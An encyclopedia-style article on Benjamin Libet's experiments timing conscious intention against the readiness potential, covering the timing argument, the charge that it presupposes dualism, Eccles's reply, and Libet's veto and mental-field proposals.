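# Conscious intention before brain activity, and the timing argument from Libet's experiment

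## Libet's experiment and the argument from timing

In the early 1980s the American physiologist Benjamin Libet tried to measure when people become aware of intending to move, and to compare that moment with the start of the brain activity that leads up to the movement. The brain activity started about a third of a second earlier. Many readers concluded that conscious decisions do not start voluntary movements, and some also concluded that nobody has free will. Others accept most of the measurements but reject the inference. Their objections concern what an intention is and how it relates to the brain, so the dispute belongs largely to the philosophy of mind and action, although psychologists, neuroscientists and lawyers have also taken part. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) reports that Libet's two main papers on the experiment had more than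 6,800 citations combined by June 2021.

The result matters because it seems to conflict with the ordinary belief that a person consciously intends to move and the brain then issues the command. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023) call this the common view in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* Criminal law relies on something similar. Frith and Haggard (2018) point out in *Volition and the Brain* that the legal definition of an action requires a physical movement, a conscious intent and the right causal relation between them.

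### The readiness potential

Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltage changes from the brain. In 1965 Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that a slow negative shift in this voltage comes before movements that people make at their own pace. The shift is only a few microvolts, so it is hard to see in a single recording. Researchers therefore record many movements, line up the recordings at the moment each movement began, and average them. Activity unrelated to the movement tends to cancel out, leaving a gradual build-up that can start a second or more before the muscle contracts. Kornhuber and Deecke named it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential (RP).

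Someone who flexes a finger on a whim does not usually notice a second passing between the decision and the movement. The neurobiologist John Eccles supposed that the person must nevertheless become conscious of the intention before the readiness potential (RP) begins. According to the philosophy website Information Philosopher, Libet set out to test that prediction.

### How the experiment worked

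For *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) recruited six right-handed college students. One student's brain recordings were too poor for much use, so the analysis is based on the other five. After at least one half-day of training, each student returned for six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart.

The student half reclined in a lounge chair and looked at the centre of a small round screen about two metres away. A spot of light moved clockwise near the edge of the screen like a second hand, but completed a revolution in 2.56 seconds. The rim was numbered like an ordinary clock, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms). The student let the spot go round once and then, whenever they felt like it, abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand. In most sessions, the experimenters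 also told the student to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to act.

Libet wanted a movement that had no outside trigger and that the student would recognise as his or her own. Libet (1999) later gave these as the two marks of a voluntary act. A twitch that a surgeon produces by stimulating the motor cortex lacks the second mark, because patients report that the stimulator imposed it on them.

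Electrodes over the forearm recorded the muscle's electrical activity, and the start of that activity served as time zero. A computer averaged the scalp recordings from each series of 40 movements into one RP. The experimenters determined when each RP began in two ways. They looked by eye for the start of the main negative shift, and they calculated the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay.

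For the second measurement, students reported a few seconds after each movement where the spot had been when they first became aware of "wanting" to move. The experimenters converted this position into a time relative to the muscle activity, called W. The W of a series is the mean of its 40 reports. The experimenters also described the experience to students as an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", and the students mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". In some sessions the students read the position off the dial, and in others they judged only whether the spot's final position came earlier or later on the dial than the one they remembered. The two methods gave much the same values.

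Nobody can check a report of when an urge began against the urge itself, so the experimenters ran series in which the student made no movement and timed a faint electrical pulse to the back of the hand. The pulse came at unpredictable moments, but the experimenters knew its true time, and the difference between the reported and true times gave an estimate of each student's error with the clock. On average the students placed the pulse 47 ms too early. In other series they moved as before but reported when they became aware of actually moving. The reported times averaged 86 ms before the muscle became active, which nobody had expected. Libet and colleagues suggested that the students were sensing the outgoing command to the muscle, not the feeling of the moving hand. Reported awareness of wanting to move came more than 100 ms earlier still, which the experimenters took as a sign that students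 could tell the two experiences apart.

### What Libet found

Most later writers quote the figures from Libet's 1985 article, *Unconscious cerebral initiative and the role of conscious will in voluntary action*. For spontaneous movements, the RP begins about 550 ms before the muscle activity and W falls about 200 ms before it, a gap of about 350 ms. Correcting W for the error in the skin-pulse series moves it to about 150 ms before the movement and widens the gap to about 400 ms.

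These round numbers are based on a division of the RPs into types, according to their shape, their onset and what the students said after each series. Type I RPs came from series in which the students recalled some planning ahead, though only for a minority of the 40 movements. Type II RPs came from series in which they recalled no planning and described each urge as arriving suddenly, out of nowhere. A small third group, type III, also came from wholly spontaneous series but began later. The 1983 averages, in ms, are as follows.

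| RP type | Preplanning reported | Number of series | RP onset before movement | W before movement | Gap (main shift) | Gap (90% of area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | In some movements | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | 825 | 522 |
| II | None | 20 | 535 | 192 | 343 | 333 |
| III | None | 5 | 270 | 183 | 87 | 334 |

(The type I figures do not quite subtract as printed; Libet and colleagues speak in their text of a gap of about 800 ms.)

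The timing argument depends mainly on type II RPs. If a student has been thinking "I'll go soon", an early RP might reflect that conscious thought, and the gap between the RP and the final urge would prove little. Students reported no such thought before type II RPs, which still began a third of a second before the urge. Later researchers have made little use of the distinction between the two types, and Frith and Haggard could find it nowhere else in the literature. They also note that the students were told about spontaneity in their instructions and then reported it afterwards, which makes its meaning hard to judge.

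In all 37 series the averaged RP began before the mean W, although in two of the type III series the margin was under 20 ms. In 26 of the 36 series that the experimenters checked trial by trial, no individual W report came before the start of the averaged RP. The main exception to this order is a student who tended to time the skin pulse too late. Correcting for that error narrowed the gap and, in two sessions, put W slightly ahead of the RP on the area measure.

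Five students are a small sample for a general claim about the will, but the order of events has held up fairly well in later experiments. Braun and colleagues pooled these and found that brain activity preceded the reported intention by 479 ms on average, though only six studies had measured that interval and the estimate is uncertain. Researchers disagree more about whether the RP and the clock measure what Libet thought they did.

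### The timing argument

Libet concluded that the brain begins to initiate a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously, and that the conscious intention therefore does not initiate it. The measurements alone do not yield this. Libet also needed a view about when a conscious intention would have to occur if it did initiate the act, and he stated one in the 1985 article: the experience of intending should "precede or at least coincide with" the onset of the specific brain processes that mediate the act. With that assumption in place, the argument runs:

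1. If a conscious intention initiates a voluntary act, the experience of that intention precedes or at least coincides with the onset of the specific brain processes that mediate the act.
2. The onset of the RP marks the onset of those processes.
3. W marks the time of the conscious intention.
4. The onset of the RP precedes W.
5. Therefore the conscious intention does not initiate the act.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the four premises has to accept the conclusion. But the premises are of different kinds. The experiment directly supports premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 connect the two measurements to what they are supposed to measure.

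For premise 2, the argument needs the relevant processes to be under way by the time the RP begins, and they can start earlier. The RP probably reflects activity in only part of the brain, so other regions may have become active before it, which would widen the gap. But the argument also needs the RP to be part of those processes, and some later experimenters doubt that it is.

In premise 3, the time a person reports is used as the time of the intention. Triggiani and colleagues distinguish the two, and also separate the intention from the person's awareness of it. On their account, Libet placed the start of the intention 550 ms before the movement, the start of awareness 150 ms before it, and the reported time 200 ms before it. If so, the "conscious intention" in premise 3 is the awareness, and the premise doesn't specify when the intention itself began.

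Premise 1 is different again, because it states what initiating an act would require, which no recording of brain activity could establish. It has intuitive appeal. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) describes a common intuition close to it, that if people have free will, brain signals reflecting a decision should appear only after the decision. Frith and Haggard present Libet's reasoning as applying the rule that causes must precede their effects.

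That rule is sound enough, but it doesn't fully support premise 1. It implies that an intention arising 200 ms before a movement cannot have caused brain activity that began 350 ms before the intention, but it leaves open whether the intention caused the movement, which came later. The conclusion follows from the rule only if initiating an act means starting the whole chain of brain events that leads to it. Libet assumes this when he uses the word "initiate", and he doesn't defend it separately.

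The argument doesn't depend on the claim, often made alongside it, that the brain has already "decided" by the time the person becomes aware of anything. Libet and colleagues did write that the brain "decides", in quotation marks, but they immediately offered the weaker alternative that it prepares to initiate the act. Schlosser, in *Free Will and the Unconscious Precursors of Choice*, treats the two claims separately. Even if the early RP reflects an unconscious urge rather than a decision, and the person consciously decides only after noticing the urge, a process specific to the coming movement would still have been running before the conscious intention appeared. Schlosser takes this to be central to Libet's challenge. On his reading, the problem is not simply that the intention has earlier causes, which nearly everyone can accept.

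Libet also had an explanation for the late arrival of awareness. In earlier work he had stimulated the part of the cortex that handles touch, and found that patients felt nothing unless the train of pulses lasted about half a second. *Decoding time from space*, a review of rotating-clock methods, describes the experiments on volition as a continuation of that research. In 1983 Libet and colleagues proposed that the experience of intending to act might likewise need a substantial period of brain activity before it could occur. This proposal is hard to reconcile with premise 1, since an experience that takes several hundred milliseconds of brain activity to produce could hardly appear at the start of that activity.

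### Two conclusions that Libet did not draw

The conclusion of the timing argument concerns the start of an act. Libet rejected the inference from this to the claim that conscious intention does nothing at all. W falls 150 to 200 ms before the muscle activity, and he thought a person could use this interval to stop the movement, an ability he called the veto. In the 1985 article, he also left open the possibility that a conscious trigger is necessary for the movement to go ahead. In the 1983 paper, Libet and colleagues did not extend the finding to every voluntary act. They wrote that the evidence did not exclude conscious initiation and control when a person deliberates about whether to act, or about which of several things to do.

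Others were less cautious. According to Braun and colleagues, several authors have used the result to question whether conscious mental states cause behaviour in general. Schlosser thinks that, even on a charitable reading of the challenge, the evidence suggests but does not demonstrate that intentions of this immediate kind merely accompany the processes that move the body, with a possible exception for the veto. Demonstrating this would require showing that the movement would have happened in the same way without the conscious intention, which a comparison of onset times cannot do.

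The other conclusion is that there is no free will. *Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges "on the way to integrative human neuroscience"* describes a radical position, defended by several neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, that the conscious self can only confirm what the brain has already determined. The psychologists John Bargh and Daniel Wegner built on the experiment to argue that free will does not exist. In *Conscious Intention and Brain Activity* (Haggard and Libet, 2001), an exchange between the two researchers, Patrick Haggard wrote that if the moment of conscious intention follows the onset of the RP, "conscious free will cannot exist". Libet did not go so far. He thought that the ordinary conception of free will needed revision, and that what remained of free will was the veto.

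Getting from the timing argument's conclusion to "no free will" takes a further premise, that a person acts freely only if a conscious intention initiates the act. Some philosophers deny this. Schlosser defends an account on which free will requires the ability to do otherwise and the absence of constraints such as coercion, but not a power to initiate. Someone who holds that view could accept all four premises and the conclusion, and still think that Libet's students flexed their wrists freely.

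### Three positions on mind and brain

Much of the dispute over premise 1 depends on what a conscious decision is. Three positions from the philosophy of mind come up repeatedly.

Physicalism is the view that mental states are, or are wholly realised by, physical states. For a physicalist, a decision to move is a brain event, and it can cause the hand to move just as other brain events have effects. Many theories of action are at least compatible with this. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes a family of these theories which hold that conscious intentions must help to cause intentional actions, but allow that the intentions may be reducible to physical states or supervene on them (they could not differ without a physical difference).

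According to interactionist dualism, the mind is non-physical, and mind and brain affect each other. A decision to move is a non-physical event that acts on the brain, which then moves the hand. Eccles held a version of this view. In the 2001 exchange, Haggard remarked that the doctrine of conscious free will seems, at first sight, "strongly dualist", because on that doctrine a mental state sets off events in the motor areas of the brain.

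Epiphenomenalism is the view that conscious states are effects of brain activity and cause nothing themselves. On this view, brain activity produces both the hand movement and the experience of deciding to make it, and the experience has no effect on the movement. Neafsey (2021), in *Conscious intention and human action*, frames the debate over Libet as a choice between epiphenomenalism and the view that consciousness is a cause of action.

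An epiphenomenalist accepts the timing argument's conclusion whatever the order of W and the RP. On this view, if W had come before the RP, even earlier brain activity would have produced the experience, which would still have had no effects. To an interactionist dualist, premise 1 can look like a natural prediction, since the mind acts first and the brain responds. The premise is harder to interpret for a physicalist, who holds that the conscious intention is itself brain activity or is wholly realised by it. The intention can then come before the processes that mediate the act only if those processes do not include that brain activity.

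## Can a conscious intention come before brain activity?

Premise 1 of the timing argument requires the experience of intending to precede, or at least coincide with, the onset of the brain processes that mediate the act. Anyone who thinks that intentions are themselves brain activity may wonder how an intention could come before it. Some of Libet's critics concluded that it could not, and that his argument makes sense only for a dualist. The strength of this objection, the dualism charge, depends on which brain activity the intention has to precede.

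### What the intention would have to precede

The most demanding requirement is that the intention comes before any relevant brain activity. A living person's brain is always active, so "relevant" must mean activity that contributes specifically to the intention or to the movement. A student in Libet's laboratory would meet this requirement only by forming the intention to flex a wrist before any brain activity related to flexing it, or to deciding to flex it, had begun.

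A different requirement is that the intention exists before its neural basis, which is the brain activity that it consists in, is realised by or directly depends on. Other relevant brain activity may come before the intention.

The weakest requirement is that the intention comes before motor preparation, the brain activity that prepares the particular movement. A student could meet this requirement even if many brain events led up to the intention, as long as none of them was preparing the wrist movement.

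On the simplest form of physicalism, an intention is identical to its neural basis. Psychologists and physiologists describe this single event in different words, but it has only one starting time. The intention therefore can't begin 100 ms before its neural basis, because an event can't begin before itself.

Other physicalists say that brain activity realises the intention without being strictly identical to it, roughly as sliding a piece of wood across a board realises a chess move. The player could have made the same move on a screen, but in either case the move doesn't happen before the player slides the piece or clicks. On this view too, the intention and its neural basis start together.

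In a published comment on a paper by Fischborn about Libet-style experiments, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias mentions theories on which a mental state can extend beyond the brain. For example, the letters on a screen might be a component of a writer's decision about how to finish a sentence. On these theories too, the decision could not come before brain activity, because the brain would still supply some of its components and the decision would be incomplete without them.

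Brain processes take time, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a pattern of brain activity has to continue for 300 ms before a person has any experience of intending. A physicalist could say that the intention is the whole process, which begins when the pattern begins and becomes conscious later. Or they could say that the conscious intention is only the state the brain reaches after 300 ms, so its neural basis is the activity at that moment and the preceding activity is among its causes. The intention doesn't come before its neural basis on either description. But an interval like Libet's 350 ms could be the time one process takes to become conscious on the first description, or a delay between two different processes on the second.

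Some views, such as epiphenomenalism, treat a conscious intention as an effect of brain activity rather than a form of it. If effects never begin before their causes, the intention cannot begin before the activity that produces it. Velmans, in *Preconscious Free Will*, suggests something similar about Libet's result, that the experienced wish to flex the wrist may be one output of earlier brain processes that select the response. This reasoning applies only to the activity that produces the intention. The brain might still produce the experience of intending before it readies the wrist.

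For an interactionist dualist, a conscious intention can exist before any relevant brain activity and then cause it, if the intention is a non-physical event that acts on the brain from outside. In the purest version of the view, the intention has no neural basis that it could precede. Eccles expected the intention to come first, though other dualists give the brain a larger role.

Without an outside influence of this kind, the intention could come before all the relevant brain activity only if causes can come after their effects, so that brain activity produces an intention that occurred a moment earlier. That would be a drastic assumption to make for the sake of premise 1.

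| View of the conscious intention | Before any relevant brain activity? | Before its own neural basis? | Before motor preparation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to brain activity, or realised by it | No | No | Possible |
| A separate effect of brain activity | Only with backward causation | Only with backward causation | Possible |
| Non-physical, acting on the brain from outside | Possible | Has no neural basis, in the purest version | Possible |

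The impossibilities in this table differ in strength. An event that begins before itself is a contradiction, and no experiment could bear on it. There is no contradiction in an intention that begins before any relevant brain activity. Readers easily follow ghost stories in which characters intend things without a working brain. Such an intention does conflict with physicalism about human minds, which most scientists accept but which could in principle be false.

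A critic who calls premise 1 incoherent must show both that the premise requires the intention to precede its own neural basis and that the intention is identical to that basis. A critic who says only that the premise conflicts with physicalism can argue instead that it requires the intention to precede all relevant brain activity. If the premise requires only that the intention precede motor preparation, both criticisms fail.

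### The charge against Libet

Libet's 1985 article appeared with several dozen responses from other researchers. R. J. Nelson titled his response "Libet's dualism", and Charles Wood titled his "Pardon, your dualism is showing".

The charge rests on the physicalist view that every conscious intention has a neural basis. That basis will have causes, many of them also in the brain, so some relevant brain activity will come before every conscious intention, however carefully or freely the person decides. Finding such activity would surprise only someone who expected the intention to reach the brain from outside.

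The neuroscientist Bill Skaggs makes the same charge in a post on a philosophy blog. He thinks that some of the 1985 commentators recognised the dualism in Libet's thinking, but that none of them explained it very clearly. To report the time of a decision, a subject in the experiment must note where the spot is and store its position in short-term memory. Both are brain processes, so something in the brain must trigger them. If nothing did, Skaggs writes, "that would be a miracle". He concludes that a dualist cannot make sense of Libet's result, and that for everybody else the result is inevitable, at least in its general outline.

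Skaggs also calls Libet both a thoroughgoing dualist and a "Cartesian materialist", a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The two labels are hard to reconcile, because a Cartesian materialist, in Dennett's sense, does not believe in a non-physical mind but still imagines a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious. When a reader objected that dualists could explain the result, Skaggs said he had meant the picture Gilbert Ryle called the "ghost in the machine", in which the brain is a machine and the mind operates it. He would not claim that the result rules out more careful forms of dualism, though he thinks the view of mind and brain as separate substances would have difficulty with it.

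This makes the charge easier to believe, because someone can rely on the picture of an operator without believing in souls. It also weakens the charge, because even if Libet found the picture natural, his argument might work without it.

Scientists sometimes write as if the brain and the whole person were two subjects who can be in different psychological states, as in "my brain knew before I did". Mudrik and Maoz (2014), in *Me & my brain*, call this the "double-subject fallacy". They find it in peer-reviewed articles as well as popular books, and regard it as a sign of dualistic intuitions in researchers who would not openly endorse dualism. Maoz, Sita and colleagues (2019), in *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?*, call this "closet dualism" and cite Libet's 1983 paper as an example.

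In *Is Free Will an Illusion?*, Nahmias quotes two remarks that treat the person and the decider as separate, with the decider acting first. The neuroscientist Sam Harris writes that "your brain has already determined what you will do". John-Dylan Haynes, who has run later experiments of Libet's kind, asks how he can call a will his own if he doesn't know when it occurred or what it has decided. Nahmias describes his own case differently in an article for Scientific American. Neurons were active in his brain while he was imagining what he might write, and he thinks that activity explains both how he came to imagine the options and why he has free will.

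Maoz and colleagues suspected that such language might lead people to excuse wrongdoers by making the brain seem like an outside force. In a first experiment, people judged a driver slightly less guilty when the description blamed "Jim's brain" for his aggressive feelings. The effect disappeared in two larger experiments with about 1,800 people each. The language may be confused, but these experiments give no reason to think it changes judgments of guilt.

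Maoz and colleagues replace "the brain knows our decisions before we do", which treats the brain and the person as two subjects, with the statement that decision processes run unconsciously before people have conscious access to them. The new statement mentions only one subject, and a physicalist can accept it. But it is still a substantial claim that could be false, and it is close to what Libet concluded, so the problem raised by the timing argument remains after the rewording.

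### Could the result have been otherwise?

The critics are right that some brain activity was bound to come before the students' intentions. But Libet found a specific kind of activity, a build-up of the kind that comes before movements, under way about a third of a second before W. Physicalism does not predict this, and Skaggs himself accepts that the precise timing was not inevitable.

A physicalist can also hold that the conscious intention is a brain process and that the RP reflects only motor preparation. The experiment then compares the times of two brain processes, and either might have come first.

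An example with invented times shows how this could work. Suppose that one network of brain regions realises the conscious intention to flex the wrist now, that a different network readies the wrist, and that activity in the intention network helps cause the movement. All times are in milliseconds before the muscle becomes active.

| Invented case | Activity begins in the intention network | Conscious intention begins | Motor preparation begins |
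|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt intention | 700 | 700 | 550 |
| Gradual intention | 1,000 | 700 | 550 |
| Late intention | 200 | 200 | 550 |

In the case of the abrupt intention, the person consciously intends to move 150 ms before motor preparation begins. Nothing non-physical is involved, and the intention does not precede its own neural basis. If the person reported the time accurately and the RP marked the start of motor preparation, the experimenters would find W at 700 ms before the movement and the RP at 550 ms, the reverse of Libet's order. In the case of the late intention, they would find an order like Libet's. Both cases are compatible with physicalism, so physicalism does not imply either order.

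A conscious intention cannot start before the brain activity that underlies it, just as a song cannot start before the singer's vocal cords begin to vibrate, and no experiment is needed to show this. But if the intention and the motor preparation in Libet's students were different processes, either could have started first, and finding out which did requires observation, as it would with a singer and a dancer.

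Skaggs's own remarks in the discussion under his post suggest something similar. He compares the RP to the roar of a football crowd, which indicates that a team has scored but is not the scoring itself. The roar comes after the goal, so if the comparison is right, the decision comes before the RP and the subject reports it as happening later than it did. This order of events doesn't require a nonphysical mind, but it does require a gap between making a decision and being aware of it. Skaggs doubts in any case that a decision is identical to any one event in the brain.

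A physicalist can therefore make sense of Premise 1. Libet can answer the charge by pointing to the words "or at least coincide". In the abrupt case, the activity that realises the intention also helps to bring about the movement, so it is one of the processes that mediate the act, and it is the earliest of them. The intention therefore begins when those processes begin, which satisfies the premise.

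The cause of this earliest process need not be specific to the act, so it need not count as relevant brain activity. A noise in the corridor, a feeling of boredom or a random fluctuation could prompt a student to move without being the start of a process for flexing a wrist. Physicalism implies that there will be earlier activity of some sort, but not that this activity will already be directed at the movement.

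### Whether this rescues premise 1

The gradual intention is a harder case for Libet. The person again consciously intends to move at 700 ms, well before motor preparation, and an experiment that recorded only the RP and W would give the same result as in the abrupt case. But activity in the intention network has already been building for 300 ms. If that build-up is one of the specific processes that mediate the act, the intention comes after those processes have begun, so by premise 1 it does not initiate the movement.

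That verdict is strange, because the conscious intention comes before any preparation in the motor system and differs from the abrupt one only in taking some time to form. To satisfy premise 1, a conscious intention apparently has to appear all at once, with no earlier activity leading specifically to it. It is hard to see why a physicalist should expect this of any mental state, and Libet's own explanation of why awareness arrives late counts against it.

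A defender of the timing argument could reply that the build-up is part of the intention, so the intention begins at 1,000 ms, when the process does. But premise 1 is about the experience of intending, which doesn't begin until 700 ms. The reply works only if an intention can begin before the person is aware of it, and in that case the intention could also have begun before awareness in the 350 ms between the RP and W.

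The defender might instead weaken the premise and require only that the conscious intention come no later than the onset of motor preparation. An experiment could test this requirement, which has no connection with dualism. But it assumes that the RP reflects only motor preparation. As a reason for doubt, Fischborn cites the researchers Susan Pockett and Suzanne Purdy, who write that waveforms resembling RPs also occur before expected events that are not movements. If the RP includes some of the activity that later realises the conscious intention, the interval between the RP and W is partly the time that the intention takes to form. The experiment would then no longer compare an intention with a separate process of preparation.

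Fischborn also points out that Libet's equipment stored only the 1.4 seconds of brain activity before each movement. The recordings therefore could not show whether the same kind of activity often occurred without a decision or movement following it.

The best defence of the timing argument comes from Schlosser. His version requires only an unconscious process that is specific to the coming movement and begins before the conscious intention. The RP does not have to be purely motor or come from a single part of the brain. Schlosser counts a neural process as unconscious if it is not associated with any of the person's conscious states and the person could not become aware of it.

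This answers the simplest form of the dualism charge, because the complaint is not merely that an intention has earlier causes. A physicalist can accept every part of Schlosser's description and can imagine a brain in which the activity correlated with a conscious intention comes first. It is uncertain whether the early RP fits the description. It might be less specific to the movement than he supposes, or it might be part of the neural basis of the conscious intention, in which case it would not be unconscious in his sense. He cites other recordings in which activity that differs between left-hand and right-hand movements, and so is more plausibly specific, also precedes the reported time of the decision.

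A defender of Libet can also say that any dualism belongs to the view Libet was arguing against. On this account, premise 1 describes what ordinary people think conscious initiation would be, and Libet showed that it does not happen. Haynes presents his own work this way in a passage Fischborn quotes, saying that the findings address a "naïve folk-psychological intuition" that a decision is not fully determined by brain activity when a person makes it. Skaggs reaches a similar view from the opposite side, since he thinks the intuitive concept of free will is itself dualistic.

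The defence clears Libet of a confusion, but it narrows his argument. If premise 1 only states what a dualist expects, the timing argument counts against dualist initiation but not against conscious intentions as a physicalist understands them. The argument would also rest on a claim about what ordinary people believe, which Libet did not test.

Nahmias thinks that scientists who write about free will often have two different worries and sometimes treat them as one. One is that conscious mental states do not affect behaviour, for instance because they occur too late. The other is that *non-physical* mental states do not affect behaviour, because only physical states do. The second worry troubles only people who hoped for a non-physical mind, and it doesn't imply the first, which would trouble almost anyone. As Nahmias points out, a conscious state can affect behaviour if the neural processes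 that realise it do.

He also offers an outline for checking such arguments: free will requires that X is false, science shows that X is true, and so people lack free will. The argument works only if X is the same claim in both premises. The outline shows how the two worries about Libet's experiment can support each other. If X is "brain activity produces our decisions", the scientific premise is easy to accept, but a physicalist has no reason to think that free will requires X to be false. If X is "conscious intentions have no effect on what we do", the conflict with free will is much clearer, but the order of the RP and W does not establish X.

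The dualism charge therefore succeeds against anyone who is troubled simply because brain activity came before the students' intentions. It does not succeed against every form of the timing argument, because a physicalist can state premise 1 as the claim that a conscious intention initiates an act only if the intention's neural basis begins no later than any other brain process specific to the act. But this version of the premise loses much of its appeal. It is natural to think the intention must come first if the mind operates the brain like a machine, but a physicalist who takes the intention to be one brain process among others needs a reason to think so.

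A driver approaching a crossing may hold a foot over the brake before deciding whether to stop. The leg is then prepared for a particular movement before the driver intends to make it. If the driver decides to brake and presses the pedal, few people would deny that the decision started the braking. Someone who thinks Libet's students were different has to explain why their intentions came too late to start the movement if they came after preparation had begun.

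## What dualist theories predict about timing

Eccles, who had expected conscious intentions to come before the readiness potential (RP), remained a dualist after Libet found the opposite order. He explained how in "Mental summation", a short response to Libet's article published in 1985.

Interactionist dualism doesn't by itself predict whether conscious intention or brain activity comes first. If mind and brain affect each other, the brain may influence the mind before the mind acts on the brain. To get a prediction, a dualist has to say what the mind takes from the brain before it forms an intention. If it takes nothing, W should come first. If the brain supplies the urge to move, or affects when the mind acts, some relevant brain activity should come before W.

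### Eccles's hypothesis

The electrical activity of the cortex rises and falls constantly, even at rest. In some phases, the nerve cells that could help to start a movement are closer to firing, so a small push has more effect. Eccles proposed that a non-physical intention to move tends to occur during these excitable phases. On his account, the mind uses phases that arise without it. This requires the brain to influence the mind in some way, since otherwise the intention could coincide with the right phase only by chance.

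The early RP then results from how experimenters process their recordings. The movement follows the intention after a fairly regular delay, so lining up the recordings at the movement also roughly lines up the excitable phases. Fluctuations at unrelated moments would cancel out in the average, but these remain because the intentions have in effect selected them, so the average shows the rise that led into each phase.

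Suppose the voltage fluctuates around zero, with values that follow a bell curve, and ρ(τ) is the correlation between its values at two moments τ milliseconds apart. If intentions tend to occur when the voltage has reached an average level *a*, and their timing depends only on the level at that moment, the average voltage τ milliseconds earlier is *a* × ρ(τ). In an invented example, *a* is 4 microvolts in the negative direction, the correlation halves every 150 ms, and the intention comes 200 ms before the movement. The average is then 2 microvolts at 350 ms before the movement, 1 at 500 ms and half a microvolt at 650 ms. This looks like a gradual build-up that starts well before the intention, although the brain did not begin to prepare a movement at that time on any single trial.

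Eccles also had to explain how the intention could affect the brain. When a nerve impulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, it may or may not release a packet of chemical transmitter. Eccles suggested that the intention alters the probability of release. He and the physicist Friedrich Beck later worked on a quantum-mechanical version, meant to let the mind act on synapses without adding energy to the brain.

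On this account, no single release would break a physical law, but the total might. If 10,000 synapses each had an independent 25 per cent chance of releasing a packet, about 2,500 would do so, and chance would rarely move that total by more than about 100. If an intention raised the probability to 30 per cent, the expected total would be 3,000, far outside the normal range. A mind that acts through probabilities would therefore have a measurable statistical effect, though not one that scalp electrodes could detect.

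Eccles accepted premise 4 of the timing argument, that the RP begins before W, but rejected premise 2, that the onset of the RP marks the onset of the specific processes that mediate the act. On his hypothesis, the early part of the RP reflects a fluctuation that would have passed without any movement if the mind hadn't used it. So the fact that the RP begins before W doesn't refute dualism as such.

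But the hypothesis gives dualism little support. Eccles had predicted one order and then explained the other, and neither order is evidence for a theory that fits both. His explanation of the RP also relies entirely on the fluctuations and the averaging. Researchers have since modelled the RP as a fluctuation without any non-physical intention, so a physicalist can accept that part of the hypothesis and reject the rest. The hypothesis also explains type II RPs better than type I RPs, which began about a second before the movement in series where students recalled some planning. Eccles would probably have to say that planning produces its own brain activity.

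### The veto

Libet himself proposed that the conscious mind acts later, when it can veto the movement. By his corrected figures, a person becomes aware of the urge to move about 150 ms before the muscle becomes active. He thought the last 50 ms or so were too late for a veto, because by then the motor cortex is already activating the nerve cells in the spinal cord. That leaves about 100 ms for the veto.

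This was hard to test because the experimenters used the onset of muscle activity to line up their recordings, and a vetoed movement has no such onset. Students in the main experiment did mention suppressing urges and then waiting for another, but the equipment could not average the brain activity from those moments. Libet and his colleagues therefore ran a separate series in which the students prepared to move when the spot reached a position chosen in advance, then cancelled the movement 100 to 200 ms before that time. The experimenters used the chosen time instead of muscle activity to line up the recordings. *Mental Causation after Libet and Soon* describes this "M-veto" series as involving an intention to move but, like the series with skin pulses, no actual movement.

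A slow negative shift resembling an RP began about a second before the chosen time. It usually flattened or reversed about 150 to 250 ms before that time, but kept building when students did move. Libet took this as evidence that a person can stop a movement after preparation for it has begun.

The evidence is indirect. These movements had a set time, so the series did not test whether anyone can veto a spontaneous urge. The students also knew from the start that they would not move. The philosopher Alfred Mele has argued that people in this position don't intend to flex at the chosen time, and at most intend to get ready to flex. If he is right, the recordings show people starting to prepare and then stopping as planned, without overruling any intention.

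Even a clear case of a veto would not show what initiated the veto. If unconscious brain activity initiates it too, the veto gives the conscious mind no more control than the original urge did. In the 1985 article, Libet postulated that once a person is aware of an intention to act, conscious control can appear "without prior initiation by unconscious cerebral processes". The recordings neither support nor contradict this, because he never timed the awareness of a decision to veto or the brain activity before it.

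The philosophers Arthur Danto and R. J. Nelson were among those who objected that Libet's conclusions conflict with the postulate that mental states are identical to neural states. If a conscious veto is a brain event, one would expect it to develop out of earlier brain events, as the urge did. Exempting the veto looks like a way of reintroducing a non-physical mind at the last moment.

Libet answered this kind of objection in his 1999 article, writing that no theory of mind and brain, not even the identity theory, logically requires specific neural activity to precede and determine a conscious control function. He also distinguished the veto from the factors a person considers in making it. Those factors might develop unconsciously, and the decision to act on them might still be conscious from the start.

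Libet was right that the identity theory implies only that a veto begins together with its neural basis, not that an unconscious stage comes first. But he needed a reason to think that the veto is special, and his own explanation of why awareness arrives late suggested that it is not. If awareness of a veto needed even 300 ms of brain activity to develop, that activity would have to begin before the participant was aware of the urge it was supposed to stop. Calling the veto a control function instead of a new awareness avoids this problem only if a person can control something consciously without first becoming aware of doing so. Physicalists and dualists also both face the more general question of whether every act of control needs an earlier one.

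### The conscious mental field

To explain how conscious experience might act on the brain, Libet later proposed that the activity of many nerve cells gives rise to a "conscious mental field", which unifies a person's experience and can in turn alter the activity of nerve cells. The field would not be electromagnetic or any other known kind of physical field. No instrument could detect it directly, and only the person who had it could access it.

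Libet's field theory resembles interactionist dualism in allowing something other than nerve impulses and known physical forces to change what nerve cells do. Libet did not regard it as dualism in Descartes's sense, because the field could not exist without the brain. Since brain activity produces the field, some brain activity has to come before the field can influence a movement. If producing the relevant experience takes time, we would expect an RP before W, so this theory predicts the order Libet found more naturally than Eccles's original view did.

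Libet (1996) described the scientific task as finding evidence that the field and the brain influence each other, without first having to explain why or how. He had published a proposal for a test, which he called "elaborate and difficult, though feasible in principle". In a patient who already needed a piece of cortex removed, a surgeon would first cut all the nerve connections between a small slab of that tissue and its surroundings, while keeping its blood supply intact. The experimenters would have to keep the slab in a state similar to normal waking cortex. They would then stimulate it electrically and ask the awake patient whether they felt anything.

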